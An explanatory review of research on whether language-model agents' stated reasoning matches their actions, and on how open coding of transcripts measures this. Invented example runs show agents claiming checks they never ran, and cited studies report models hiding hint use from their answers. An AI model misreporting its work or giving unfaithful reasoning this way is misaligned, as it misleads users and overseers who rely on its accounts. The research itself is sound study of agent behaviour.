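# Coherence between stated reasoning and action in language-model agents, and how open coding measures it

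## What an agent transcript contains and what coherence means

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. At each turn, the model writes text about what to do next and issues an action, such as a shell command or a web search. The program then adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a turn limit. The resulting transcript is often long, with stated reasoning before most of the actions.

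Coherence is how well an agent's thoughts, actions and results fit together, as far as a reader can judge from the transcript. Developers care about it because a step where the action doesn't match the reasoning is a natural place to look for a fault. Users want to know whether they can trust an agent's explanation of its actions, and people who oversee agents hope to spot a harmful plan in the written reasoning before the agent carries it out. One way to study coherence is open coding, in which researchers label passages with categories they develop from the text instead of taking them from a preset list.

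### The loop and its notation

This form of the loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary agent at time t has a context c_t, the list of everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set A according to a policy π(a_t | c_t). *ReAct* enlarged the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and called an action from L a thought. A thought affects nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only adds to the context from which the model picks its later actions.

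The model in their experiments, Google's PaLM-540B, learned the format from a few worked examples in which human annotators had written their own thoughts alongside their actions. In question answering, the model wrote a thought before every action. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household where a task can take more than 50 steps, it wrote thoughts only occasionally, at points it selected itself. It solved 71% of the ALFWorld games with the best prompt that included thoughts, compared with 45% with the best prompt that left them out.

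Yao and colleagues also concluded that people could inspect the traces to understand the "decision basis" of the model's actions, but the scores do not establish this. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Even if the thoughts did improve the scores, that would not show which thought led to which action.

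For the finished record, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, supply a convenient notation. They write a trajectory, the ordered record of one run, as

T = [(t1, a1, r1), (t2, a2, r2), ..., (tn, an, rn)]

where ti is a thought (the letter no longer stands for time), ai is the action that follows it, and ri is the result of that action, such as compiler output or a test report. The neat triples are partly the researchers' own work. Two of the three programming agents in their study, RepairAgent and OpenHands, store reasoning, actions and results in separate fields. AutoCodeRover does not, so Bouzenia and Pradel wrote a rule that finds tool names in its log and takes the text before each call as the thought. An agent that writes thoughts only occasionally, as in ALFWorld, would leave some of the ti empty.

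### A four-step repair

In an invented run, a user reports that the function `parse_minutes`, in the file `durations.py`, turns "1h30m" into 60 instead of 90. The function goes through the text one unit at a time, and its `return` statement sits inside the loop, so it stops after the hour.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The total is wrong only when the text has two units. I need to know more before I change anything." | Opens `durations.py` | Source code of `parse_minutes` |
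| 2 | "The `return` is inside the loop, so the function stops after the first unit. I'll move it below the loop." | Moves the `return` below the loop | File saved |
| 3 | "`test_single_unit` covers the easy case. This bug needs two units, so I should run `test_mixed_units`." | Runs `test_single_unit` | `test_single_unit` passed; 5 other tests not run |
| 4 | "`test_mixed_units` passes, so the bug is fixed. I'll submit the patch." | Submits the patch | Patch submitted |

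Step 3 contains a mismatch, meaning an action that does not carry out the thought just before it. The thought names one test, but the command runs another. Bouzenia and Pradel call this "misalignment" and warn, using a similar example, that an agent that runs unrelated tests and sees them pass may conclude that it has solved the problem. The agent makes this mistake at the start of step 4, where it misreads the result. The test report names the test that ran, but the agent treats the result as if it came from a different test.

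The patch is wrong. Each pass through the loop overwrites the total instead of adding to it, so the function now returns 30. The single-unit test passes both before and after the edit, so it doesn't reveal the bug. The faulty patch comes from step 2, where the action fully matches the thought, which shows that a coherent step can still be incorrect. Yao and colleagues found a simpler example in their own transcripts. The model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and every action in such a loop may match its thought.

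### Predicting, justifying and producing

People say loosely that a thought "explains" an action, and they can mean any of three things by it.

A thought *predicts* an action if someone who has read the transcript only up to and including that thought could guess the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a test of this kind used in research on explanation, called forward simulation, in which people try to guess a model's decision from its input and an explanation. A thought *justifies* an action if what it states is true and is a good reason for that action. A thought *produces* an action if the agent would have done something else with the thought deleted or replaced.

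Often all three claims are true of the same step. Step 2 may well be an example. The thought describes the edit and gives a sound reason for it, and a different diagnosis in the thought would presumably have led to a different edit. The other steps show how some of the claims can be true without the others, given some stipulations about what would happen if someone reran the agent.

The thought in step 4 predicts the action, because anyone who reads "I'll submit the patch" expects a submission. It does not justify the action, because its premise is false, as the test report just above it shows. If this agent would submit after any passing test, no matter what thought we put before the action, then the thought did not produce the submission either.

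The thought in step 1 only justifies the action. Wanting to know more is a good reason to open the source file, but it is an equally good reason to read the tests or reproduce the bug, so a reader could not have guessed from the thought which the agent would choose. The user's report had already named `durations.py`. If the agent still opens that file first when the thought is deleted, the thought did not cause the action.

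In step 3 the thought gives reasons for running `test_mixed_units`, so it neither predicts nor justifies running the other test. It may still be a cause of that action. This would be true if the model copied the wrong name from the thought's first sentence and would have run the right test with that sentence deleted.

A reader can judge prediction and justification from the transcript, but nothing in the table shows whether the stipulations about reruns are true. Testing them requires an intervention. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave an agent reasoning written for a different history and found that its actions largely followed the substituted reasoning. They also point out that a trace may do the computation that the next action needs, leave notes for decisions several steps later, or describe a decision without causing it.

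Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the action. It therefore belongs with the claim of production, but it requires slightly more than a causal link. Under the stipulation above, Thought 3 helped cause the action, but not through the reason it gives, so it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and stress that an explanation can have one without the other. For instance, a system trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing ones, with no guarantee that they describe how it works.

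Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human judgement of an explanation's quality to evaluate faithfulness. They argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. This matters for transcript coding because a coder who marks step 2 as a match has only compared a thought with an action, both of which are in the record. The match is a valid finding about coherence but not yet about faithfulness, since a transcript can be coherent and unfaithful throughout. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because almost any explanation loses some information and would fail a strict yes-or-no test. Six years later, the measurement problem is still open. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use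 proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

"Faithfulness" has more than one meaning. In the causal sense, a stated thought is faithful if it reflects whatever produced the action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination uses the word for agreement between a model's output and the user's input, and that many researchers confuse the two senses. Bouzenia and Pradel use it differently again when they ask whether an action "faithfully implements" the thought before it. They are looking for mismatch, and they judge the action against the thought rather than the thought against its causes.

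### What counts as a thought

The ti in the notation can stand for different kinds of text. In ReAct, and in the logs of an agent like RepairAgent, it is text the model wrote next to the action in its ordinary output. Reasoning models also generate a separate, usually much longer reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers can read this trace in full with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open models write the trace to a separate channel called "analysis".

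The companies that host the strongest models mostly withhold the trace. According to Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The readable text is a summary written by a different model, and many models return no text by default. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens through its API, although an earlier version of its guide, *Reasoning models*, describes optional summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes thought steps that always carry an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary, which may be empty.

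Several Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls on what the model has just found and what it is about to do. Anthropic describes these updates as written for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning. A coder could mistake them for reasoning, because they come immediately before the tool call, where a coder would look for a thought, and in one display mode nothing distinguishes them from summaries of reasoning.

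Reading different parts of the same runs can give very different results. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed the hint to a wrong answer. A keyword search checked for mentions of the hint separately in the reasoning trace and in the visible answer. In 55.4% of the cases only the trace mentioned it, in 32.4% both did, in 0.5% only the answer did, and in 11.8% neither did. A study of the traces alone would therefore have found that the models mention the hint about 88% of the time, compared with about 33% for a study of the answers alone. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, a companion analysis of the same data, reports a similar gap, with 87.5% for traces and 28.6% for answers.

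These percentages count mentions, which isn't enough to measure faithfulness. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. But stray keywords are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-OSS-120B had a keyword in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. The models also differed widely, and in 19.6% of cases Qwen3.5-27B had a mention only in its trace. All the models were answering single questions rather than acting as agents, so I would not expect the gap to be exactly the same for agents.

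Two studies of agents can thus report the same rate of mismatch but have measured different things. A summary of the reasoning might leave out the point where the model changed its mind, and a coder would then record a mismatch that the full trace explains. A summary might also hide a real mismatch. Bouzenia and Pradel coded reasoning that three agents had written into their own logs. Anyone who repeated their study on a current Claude model would be coding another model's summary of the reasoning, or would have no reasoning text to code.

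## How open coding of transcripts is done

Open coding began in sociology. In 1967 Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, in which they proposed forming categories from interviews and field notes, then building a theory from those categories. Social scientists often started instead with an existing theory, derived a hypothesis from it and collected data to test it. The book offers little practical advice, and the techniques that researchers now apply to agents come mostly from Strauss's later work, some of it with Juliet Corbin. In that work, open coding is the first stage of analysis and the labels are called codes.

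Psychologists were coding people's reasoning in a similar way at about the same time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles, split the transcripts into short phrases and classified each phrase. Their categories came largely from a theory of problem solving they already held, so this was not open coding. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon later argued that people give better evidence when they say their thoughts aloud as they have them than when they explain their actions afterwards. This argument depends on how human memory works, so it does not apply directly to a language model's thoughts.

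Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied grounded theory to multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task and send each other messages. They produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 types of failure. Their study is a good guide to the method in practice because they followed most of the classic procedure and describe its stages.

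An invented run helps with the details. A user asks an agent which of four shops sold the most umbrellas in March.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll look at the columns before I calculate anything." | Prints the first rows of `sales.csv` | Columns: date, shop, item, units, returned |
| 2 | "Returns shouldn't count. I'll subtract `returned` from `units` and add up March by shop." | Adds up `units` by shop for umbrellas in March | Leeds 212, York 205, Hull 120, Ripon 95 |
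| 3 | "Leeds and York are close. I'll check for duplicate rows before I answer." | Adds up `units` by shop for umbrellas in February | Leeds 140, York 151, Hull 88, Ripon 70 |
| 4 | "There are no duplicates and returns are already out, so it's Leeds." | Answers "Leeds" | Answer sent |

### Choosing the unit and the sample

Researchers first decide which unit of the transcript each label applies to. The largest unit is the whole run. Cemri and colleagues record which types of failure occur in each run, which makes systems easy to compare but does not count how often a failure happens within a run. A coder who labels each step can record where something goes wrong, such as in step 3 of the umbrella run. To study coherence, researchers often find it more useful to label a pair of neighbouring elements, such as a thought and the action after it, because the label then describes how the two fit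 together.

Bouzenia and Pradel chose to label pairs, which takes a lot of work. They labelled five kinds of pair, one within each step and four connecting a step to the next, so a run of n steps contains n + 4(n − 1) = 5n − 4 pairs. Their 120 runs had 2,822 steps in total, which gives 5 × 2,822 − 4 × 120 = 13,630 pairs, or about 14,000 as they report. They left out links between more distant elements because these are hard to label systematically. This approach would miss a mistake in the umbrella run, where the agent says in step 4 that returns are already out. That statement is false because of what the agent did in step 2, and no labelled pair spans those two steps.

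Researchers next decide which runs to read. Bouzenia and Pradel drew 40 runs at random from each of three agents, with about ten successes per agent to match the average success rate of roughly 27%. The method recommended in grounded theory is instead theoretical sampling, in which researchers choose new material based on the categories they have so far. Cemri and colleagues used it to select five multi-agent frameworks and two kinds of task, programming and mathematics, because they wanted to find types of failure that were not specific to one system.

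A random sample of 120 runs has about a 30% chance (0.99 to the power of 120) of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred. A sample chosen for variety is more likely to include rare behaviours, but researchers can't use it to estimate how common they are. The sampling method may have less effect on which categories the coding produces. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, had language models do all the coding, which made it practical to repeat the analysis with different samples. They compared four ways of sampling runs of a programming agent, including one that took the current codebook into account, and none was consistently better than the others.

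### Writing the first labels

On the first pass, the coder stays close to the text and doesn't worry about whether the labels form a system. The umbrella run might get these:

| Passage | First-pass code |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 and action 1 | looks before calculating |
| Thought 2 and action 2 | forgets the returns |
| Thought 3 and action 3 | checks the wrong thing |
| Action 2 and thought 4 | says the returns are out |
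| Result 3 and thought 4 | reports a check it never ran |

The word "forgets" in the second code gives a cause, but the transcript shows only that the agent did not subtract the returns. The agent may have taken `units` to be the figure after returns. A careful coder would write "leaves out the returns", which can be checked against the transcript.

Lu and colleagues build such a check into the format. Each of their codes consists of two to five words, the location of the passage and a short quotation as evidence. They also tell the model to name the pattern of behaviour instead of repeating the literal tool call. "Adds up February" would be accurate for step 3 but useless for finding similar cases in runs unrelated to sales.

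Researchers who use open coding differ in how much they decide in advance. Bouzenia and Pradel chose which kinds of pair to examine beforehand and left only the labels open. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) began with categories such as planning and retrieval from an existing theoretical framework for language agents, then expanded and reorganised them as they read. Starting with existing categories makes the work faster and the result easier to connect to earlier research. The risk is that coders find what the framework led them to look for, a complaint Glaser made about Strauss and Corbin's version of the method.

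### Comparing, merging and splitting

The central method in grounded theory is constant comparison. As *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* describes it, researchers compare data with data, data with codes, codes with one another, and codes with the broader categories they form. They look for similarities and differences between cases to develop more abstract ideas.

Suppose the coder's next transcript shows an agent tidying a folder of photos. The agent writes "I'll back up the folder and delete the duplicates", then deletes the duplicates without making a backup. The coder first labels this "skips the backup", then compares it with the earlier code "leaves out the returns". The two seem to describe the same behaviour, since both agents announced two operations and performed only one, so the coder merges them into "does part of the plan".

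In a third transcript, another agent writes the same sentence about the photos, makes the backup, and deletes the duplicates in the next step. The merged code, "does part of the plan", fits the first step, but nothing has gone wrong, because the agent has only spread its plan over two actions. So the coder splits the code into "dropped part" and "postponed part" and goes back to the earlier transcripts to re-sort their cases. The coder can see from a single thought and action that part of the plan is missing, but now also has to read the rest of the run to find out whether the agent did that part later.

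In step 3, the agent announced one operation and performed another, just as the agent in the earlier repair example named one test and ran a different one. The coder therefore renames the code "checks the wrong thing" to "substituted action", which covers both cases.

As they work, coders write memos, which are notes to themselves about doubts and possible connections. One for the umbrella run might read: "The agent never subtracts the returns, then writes that they're excluded. Did it lose track, or did it think `units` was already net? I can't tell from this run. Look for other runs where a skipped operation is later reported as done." The memo keeps the guess about causes out of the code and helps the coder decide what to sample next.

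*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a manual version of constant comparison on 900 transcripts. The researchers read the transcripts of three models, one model at a time. When they noticed a pattern, such as confusing two similar column names, they looked for it in later transcripts. If they first noticed it in a later model, they checked whether the earlier models had shown it too. Without that check, apparent differences between models could come from the researchers learning to notice more patterns as they read.

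Repeated merging can combine many proposed categories into one. Lu and colleagues trace the history of "edit application errors", a category for edits that an agent's tools reject or that immediately break the code. It began with nine supporting examples. By the tenth version of the codebook, the category had 84 examples and had absorbed ten proposed categories, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits". They had instructed their system to merge whenever an existing category fitted. When they reran the later stages with instructions to give adding and merging equal weight, the codebook for the same programming agent had 26 categories instead of 20, although its content was very similar. The number of categories therefore partly reflects how willing the coder is to merge, and I wouldn't read much into MAST having 14 types instead of, say, 18.

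### Grouping codes and deciding when to stop

Axial coding connects the codes to one another. Strauss and Corbin recommended asking under what conditions something happens, how the people involved respond and what follows from it. Other grounded theorists consider this too rigid and treat the stage as optional.

In the umbrella run, the codes "dropped part" and "substituted action" both belong under a broader category, actions that do not carry out the thought. The two false statements in step 4 belong under another, thoughts that misstate the record. The coder might also propose that the categories are linked, with an agent dropping an operation and later reporting it as done. One run is not enough to establish that link, and even if the sequence recurred in many runs, the order of events alone would not show that the first mistake caused the second.

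Cemri and colleagues group their 14 types into three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. They place "reasoning-action mismatch" under inter-agent misalignment, together with types such as ignoring another agent's input. This grouping makes sense in a study of agents that work in teams, but it is a poor guide to what the problem is, because the umbrella agent makes the same kind of mistake while working alone.

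Coding stops at saturation, when further data yield no new categories. Researchers disagree on how to recognise this point. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identifies four approaches to the concept and inconsistencies in how people use it. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* lists several working definitions, including the point at which new information changes the codebook little or not at all, and the point at which every code has appeared at least once in the sample. The second is hard to verify without already knowing all the codes.

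Lu and colleagues needed a stopping rule that a program could follow. Their system codes 30 transcripts per round and, for each proposed category, decides whether to add it or fit it into the existing codebook. It stops when additions make up less than 20% of the recorded decisions in two consecutive rounds. The system may therefore stop while it is still finding new categories, though more slowly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not identical to saturation as qualitative researchers understand it.

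Saturation also depends on how fine the categories are. Gao and colleagues used three levels of category and tested them on descriptions of agent behaviour they had set aside. They found no new categories at the top level and only minor variations on existing ones at the middle level. They did not expect full saturation at the most detailed level. In the photo example, a coder who had kept "does part of the plan" as one category would have reached saturation sooner than one who split it.

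For MAST, six experts examined 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, until they reached saturation, meaning they found no new types of failure. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on the work. If each spent exactly 20 hours and no two read the same transcript, they would have had to read about 310 lines a minute, so they must have skimmed much of the text or known where to look. This is probably fine for finding conspicuous failures, such as an agent repeating a step many times. An agent that runs a different query from the one it announced is much easier to miss, so saturation in MAST is weaker evidence that the experts found every kind of mismatch between stated reasoning and action.

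### Writing and freezing the codebook

The codebook turns labels that one person understands into rules that others can apply. An entry needs a definition, but most of the work goes into its limits. The entry for "dropped part" could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The thought commits the agent to two or more operations. The agent performs at least one of them and never performs another. |
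| Example | Step 2 of the umbrella run. The agent adds up the sales but never subtracts the returns. |
| Use another code | The agent performs the missing operation later, while it can still serve its purpose ("postponed part"). The agent performs an operation it did not announce in place of the one it did ("substituted action"). |
| Do not code | The thought only mentions a possibility, as in "I could also check the dates". A later thought gives a reason for leaving the operation out. The run reaches its turn limit first. |
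| Hard case | A backup that the agent makes after deleting the files is a dropped part, because it comes too late to protect them. |

Coders have to set these limits themselves, and another team could reasonably set them differently. That team might, for example, count an operation as dropped even if the agent later explains why, in order to measure how often agents depart from their plans for any reason. The two teams would report different rates from the same transcripts.

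Coders usually find gaps in the draft categories by applying them separately and comparing labels. In each of three rounds, three of the MAST experts independently labelled five transcripts from the original set, then met to discuss where they disagreed. They adjusted definitions and added, removed or merged types until their labels agreed closely. Resolving the disagreements took about ten hours, on top of the labelling. In Gao and colleagues' study, two coders discussed a trial batch for an hour and a half and agreed on explicit rules for the boundaries between categories.

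Then the researchers freeze the codebook. If they change a definition after this, they have to relabel everything, because a count that mixes two definitions means little. Testing the frozen version on new material also helps, since coders have fitted the definitions to the cases they discussed. Gao and colleagues used 30 of their reserved descriptions to improve the codebook and kept 20 others unseen for the test. Cemri and colleagues applied the finished MAST, without changes, to two systems they had not used to develop it. They do not claim that it covers every possible failure. They then used a language model to apply MAST to all 1,642 runs in the collection.

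### Reasoning-action mismatch in MAST

Cemri and colleagues define reasoning-action mismatch as a "discrepancy between the logical reasoning process and the actual actions taken" by the agent, which may lead to unexpected or undesired behaviour. Unlike the invented entry, their definition does not specify whether a postponed action counts or how far apart the reasoning and the action can be.

The example comes from HyperAgent, a programming system in which a Planner gives instructions to other agents, including a Navigator that searches the code. The task was to fix a bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python programs. Pylint printed a long error report whenever a user typed an option it did not recognise. In its own reasoning, the Navigator found the function responsible and proposed code that would catch the error and print a short message instead. Its message to the Planner named the file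 and the function and quoted some code, but left out the proposed fix. The Planner then began investigating how to change the error handling, which the Navigator had already worked out.

The action here is a message to another agent, and it is debatable whether it conflicts with the reasoning. The Navigator never wrote that it would send the fix to the Planner, but it put the fix under the heading "Final Answer" and did not include it in the message.

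Another example in the same appendix is very similar. While working on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, a Navigator thought of a possible fix but sent the Planner only code snippets. Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate "information withholding" and "disobey role specification", and don't mention mismatch. The appendix may not list every label a run received, but a coder with only the definitions and these two examples would struggle to label a third case.

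Coding is difficult partly because Cemri and colleagues want their failure types to separate root causes. They point out that information can be missing because one agent withheld it, another agent ignored it, or context was lost. A reader can see in the transcript that a message lacks information, but often can't tell why the agent left it out.

Cemri and colleagues report a figure of 13.2% for reasoning-action mismatch, which is almost certainly its share of all recorded failures rather than the share of runs in which it occurs. They do not state this explicitly, and they describe the percentages as the "prevalence" of each type across the 1,642 runs. But the percentages for the 14 types add up to 100.05, which is 100 apart from rounding. Shares of runs would normally add up to a different total, because a run can contain several types of failure.

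The two measures are related in a simple way. Since a run receives each label at most once,

share of runs with a mismatch = mismatch's share of all labels × average number of labels per run.

In Cemri and colleagues' breakdown of 400 runs with two open-weight models, the rate of reasoning-action mismatch depends heavily on whether it is calculated per label or per run. The runs received 1,887 labels, or about 4.7 each, and 147 of them were reasoning-action mismatch. That is 7.8% of the labels but 37% of the runs. The rate also varied widely between combinations of model and framework. The 100 runs that combined the model CodeLlama with the framework ChatDev had 93 of the 147 cases, while the other three combinations had between 16 and 20 cases per 100 runs.

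The paper doesn't give the average number of labels per run for the whole collection. For one framework, AG2, it reports between 2.2 and 3.1 failures per run, depending on the benchmark. If the whole collection were similar, 13.2% of the labels would correspond to between 29% and 41% of the runs. Even that range would be weak evidence about current agents, since most of the runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or weaker models.

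### Coding without the links

MAST has at least one code for how reasoning and action fit together, but many schemes have none. Besides their pairs, Bouzenia and Pradel sorted actions on their own into eight categories, such as searching the code, generating a fix and running tests. This helped them find common sequences of actions, but it would miss the mismatch in the earlier repair example, where the agent said it would run one test and ran another. Both actions fall under "run tests", so the agent would have received the same label if it had done what it said.

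Act·ONOMY, the scheme that Gao and colleagues built, is far more detailed. It has 10 top-level actions: grounding (exchanging information with users, tools and other agents), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. Below these are 46 subactions and 120 "leaf" categories. The scheme covers thoughts as well as ordinary actions. A language model picks out passages in both and labels each with a category at each of the three levels.

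Gao and colleagues developed the categories from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers, not from transcripts. They note that such descriptions may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit smaller behaviours visible only in transcripts. For example, a paper might report that its agent "reflects" without mentioning that the agent often ignores the outcome.

The labels are good for describing how agents differ overall. Gao and colleagues compared 100 runs each of HyperAgent and SWE-agent, two agents that try to fix reported software problems. Executing made up 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%. But these percentages do not show whether the agents executed what they had reasoned about. In step 3 of the umbrella run, the thought would count as planning a check and the action as executing code. The labels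 could be the same if the agent had really looked for duplicates.

A reader can recover some connections from the order of the labels. In one SWE-agent run, the agent concluded that its changes had gone through, noted that it would be prudent to test them, observed that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted. Each passage received its own label, and Gao and colleagues recognised the sequence as a pattern of submitting without verification. In 5 of 32 runs, they found an agent recognising such a limit and then submitting. The agent in the example submitted as it had said it would, so its thought predicts its action, though one can question whether the thought justifies the action. The sequence of labels revealed a doubtful decision that the agent had announced, but it would not reveal that an agent had announced one check and run another.

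Lu and colleagues compared their machine-made codebooks with a taxonomy that human experts had built from runs on several benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The codebooks included a category that the taxonomy lacked, "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which an agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. The experts may well have noticed this behaviour, but their taxonomy assigns each failure to one part of the agent, such as planning, and has no place for a failure that lies between the plan and its execution. Two graduate students checked all 17 categories that had no match in the human taxonomy, and both judged every one to be a real behaviour.

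## Coding the links between thoughts, actions and results

Bouzenia and Pradel studied the links between thoughts, actions and results, which schemes that code single thoughts or actions leave out. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at a software engineering conference in Seoul in November 2025.

### The agents and their logs

All three agents in the study fix software. RepairAgent works on Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs. AutoCodeRover and OpenHands work on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks based on problems reported in open-source projects. Bouzenia and Pradel used logs from earlier evaluations of these agents. They used version 1 of AutoCodeRover because they could not get logs for later versions.

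The agents differ in how they check their work. RepairAgent has to run tests after every fix it proposes and can take up to 40 steps. OpenHands can take up to 100 steps and often writes its own test to reproduce the bug. AutoCodeRover searches for the faulty code, writes a patch and stops without testing it. Runs averaged 34 steps for RepairAgent, 29 for OpenHands and 6 for AutoCodeRover. Each agent had 40 runs, so AutoCodeRover supplied only about 240 of the 2,822 steps.

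"Successful" has a stricter meaning for RepairAgent than for AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. Their runs count as successes if the patch passes the benchmark's tests. A RepairAgent run succeeds only if the patch passes the tests and a person judges it equivalent to the developers' fix. A wrong patch that passes the tests would therefore count as a success for AutoCodeRover and OpenHands but not for RepairAgent.

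AutoCodeRover's logs have no separate field for thoughts, so some apparent mismatches in its runs could come from the parser cutting the log in the wrong place.

Bouzenia and Pradel write that "some of the authors" labelled each pair and discussed uncertain cases with the others. Since the paper has only two authors, one person probably did most of the labelling. They mention checking agreement between coders but report no coefficient.

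### Five links and eighteen labels

Open coding produced two to five labels for each of the five links, or kinds of pair. The examples below follow those in the study.

| Link | Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought to action | Alignment | The action follows logically from the thought. | The agent writes that it needs to inspect uses of `foo`, then searches for calls to `foo`. |
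| | Mismatch ("misalignment") | The action does not reflect the thought. | The agent writes that it needs to write a fix, then reads documentation. |
| Thought to next thought | Follow-up | The second thought continues the first. | Line 161 may contain an off-by-one error; the agent should check the loop boundary there. |
| | Refinement | The second thought adds detail. | The agent should study the failing test; it should look at the assertion on line 342. |
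| | Redundancy | The second thought adds nothing new. | "The bug is in function A"; "The bug seems to happen in function A". |
| | Divergence | The second thought changes direction. | The agent needs to find the bug; it will now suggest a fix. |
| | Contradiction | The second thought conflicts with the first. | The error is in function A; the stack trace shows that it is in function B. |
| Action to next action | Follow-up | The second action is a plausible next step. | The agent writes a fix, then runs the tests. |
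| | Refinement | The second action improves or extends the first. | The agent searches for "error handling", then for "error handling in function X". |
| | Repetition | The agent does the same thing again with no new effect. | The agent reruns a test without changing the code. |
| | Divergence | The second action does not follow naturally. | The agent tries a patch, then starts searching. |
| Result to next thought | Follow-up | The thought continues logically from the result. | The tests pass; the agent thinks it can stop. |
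| | Refinement | The result makes the thought more specific. | A compiler error narrows down where the bug might be. |
| | No influence | The result does not affect the thought. | New search results arrive; the agent writes that it needs to suggest a fix. |
| | Misinterpretation | The thought misreads the result. | The result is an error; the agent writes that it has fixed the bug. |
| Result to next action | Informative | The action uses information from the result. | The agent searches for the text of an error message. |
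| | Triggering | The result directly prompts the action. | The fix works, so the agent ends the task. |
| | No influence | The result has little or no effect on the action. | The agent's next fix makes no use of the search results. |

Some of these labels can apply to reasonable behavior. In the example of a contradiction, the agent corrects its first guess after looking at evidence, as a good programmer would. Search results may have no influence because they contain nothing useful. The example of a mismatch is debatable, because reading documentation can be a sensible first step towards writing a fix. Bouzenia and Pradel give a short definition and an example for each label but no rules for borderline cases like these.

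A single mistake can also affect several links, or only some of them. In the invented repair run from the start of this report, the agent planned to run `test_mixed_units`, ran `test_single_unit` instead, saw it pass and submitted the patch. A coder could label the five pairs from step 3 onwards like this:

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| Thought 3 and action 3 | Mismatch |
| Thought 3 and thought 4 | Follow-up |
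| Action 3 and action 4 | Follow-up |
| Result 3 and thought 4 | Misinterpretation |
| Result 3 and action 4 | Triggering |

Three of the five labels show no problem. Submitting a patch after a test passes is a normal sequence of actions, and the passing test did prompt the submission. The coder can find the problem only by comparing the thoughts with what the agent ran and what was in the report.

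### How often the labels occur

The next table gives the main results as percentages of all pairs with each link. For example, the 1.4 in the first row means that 1.4% of the thought-action pairs in RepairAgent's failed runs were mismatches.

| Label | RepairAgent, success | RepairAgent, failure | OpenHands, success | OpenHands, failure | AutoCodeRover, success | AutoCodeRover, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
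| Mismatch | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Contradiction between thoughts | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy between thoughts | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Divergence between thoughts | 4.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Repetition of actions | 5.3 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Divergence between actions | 26.1 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 23.3 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| Misinterpretation of a result | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
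| Result with no influence on next thought | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Result with no influence on next action | 0.9 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 21.7 | 27.2 |

Mismatches are rare. The percentages and average run lengths imply about 65 in all 2,822 steps, with probably no more than five of those in successful runs. AutoCodeRover's 4.8% corresponds to roughly nine mismatches. Mismatches affect a larger share of runs than of steps. Twelve of the 30 failed RepairAgent runs contained one, compared with one of the ten successful runs, although the failed runs were almost twice as long and so had more chances to include a mismatch.

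Mismatch, repetition, and results with no influence on the next action are the only rows with a higher figure for failed runs than for successful runs with all three agents. For AutoCodeRover, more than a fifth of results had no influence on the next action even in successful runs, possibly because it follows a fairly fixed sequence of searching, locating and fixing, so its next action depends less on what it has just found.

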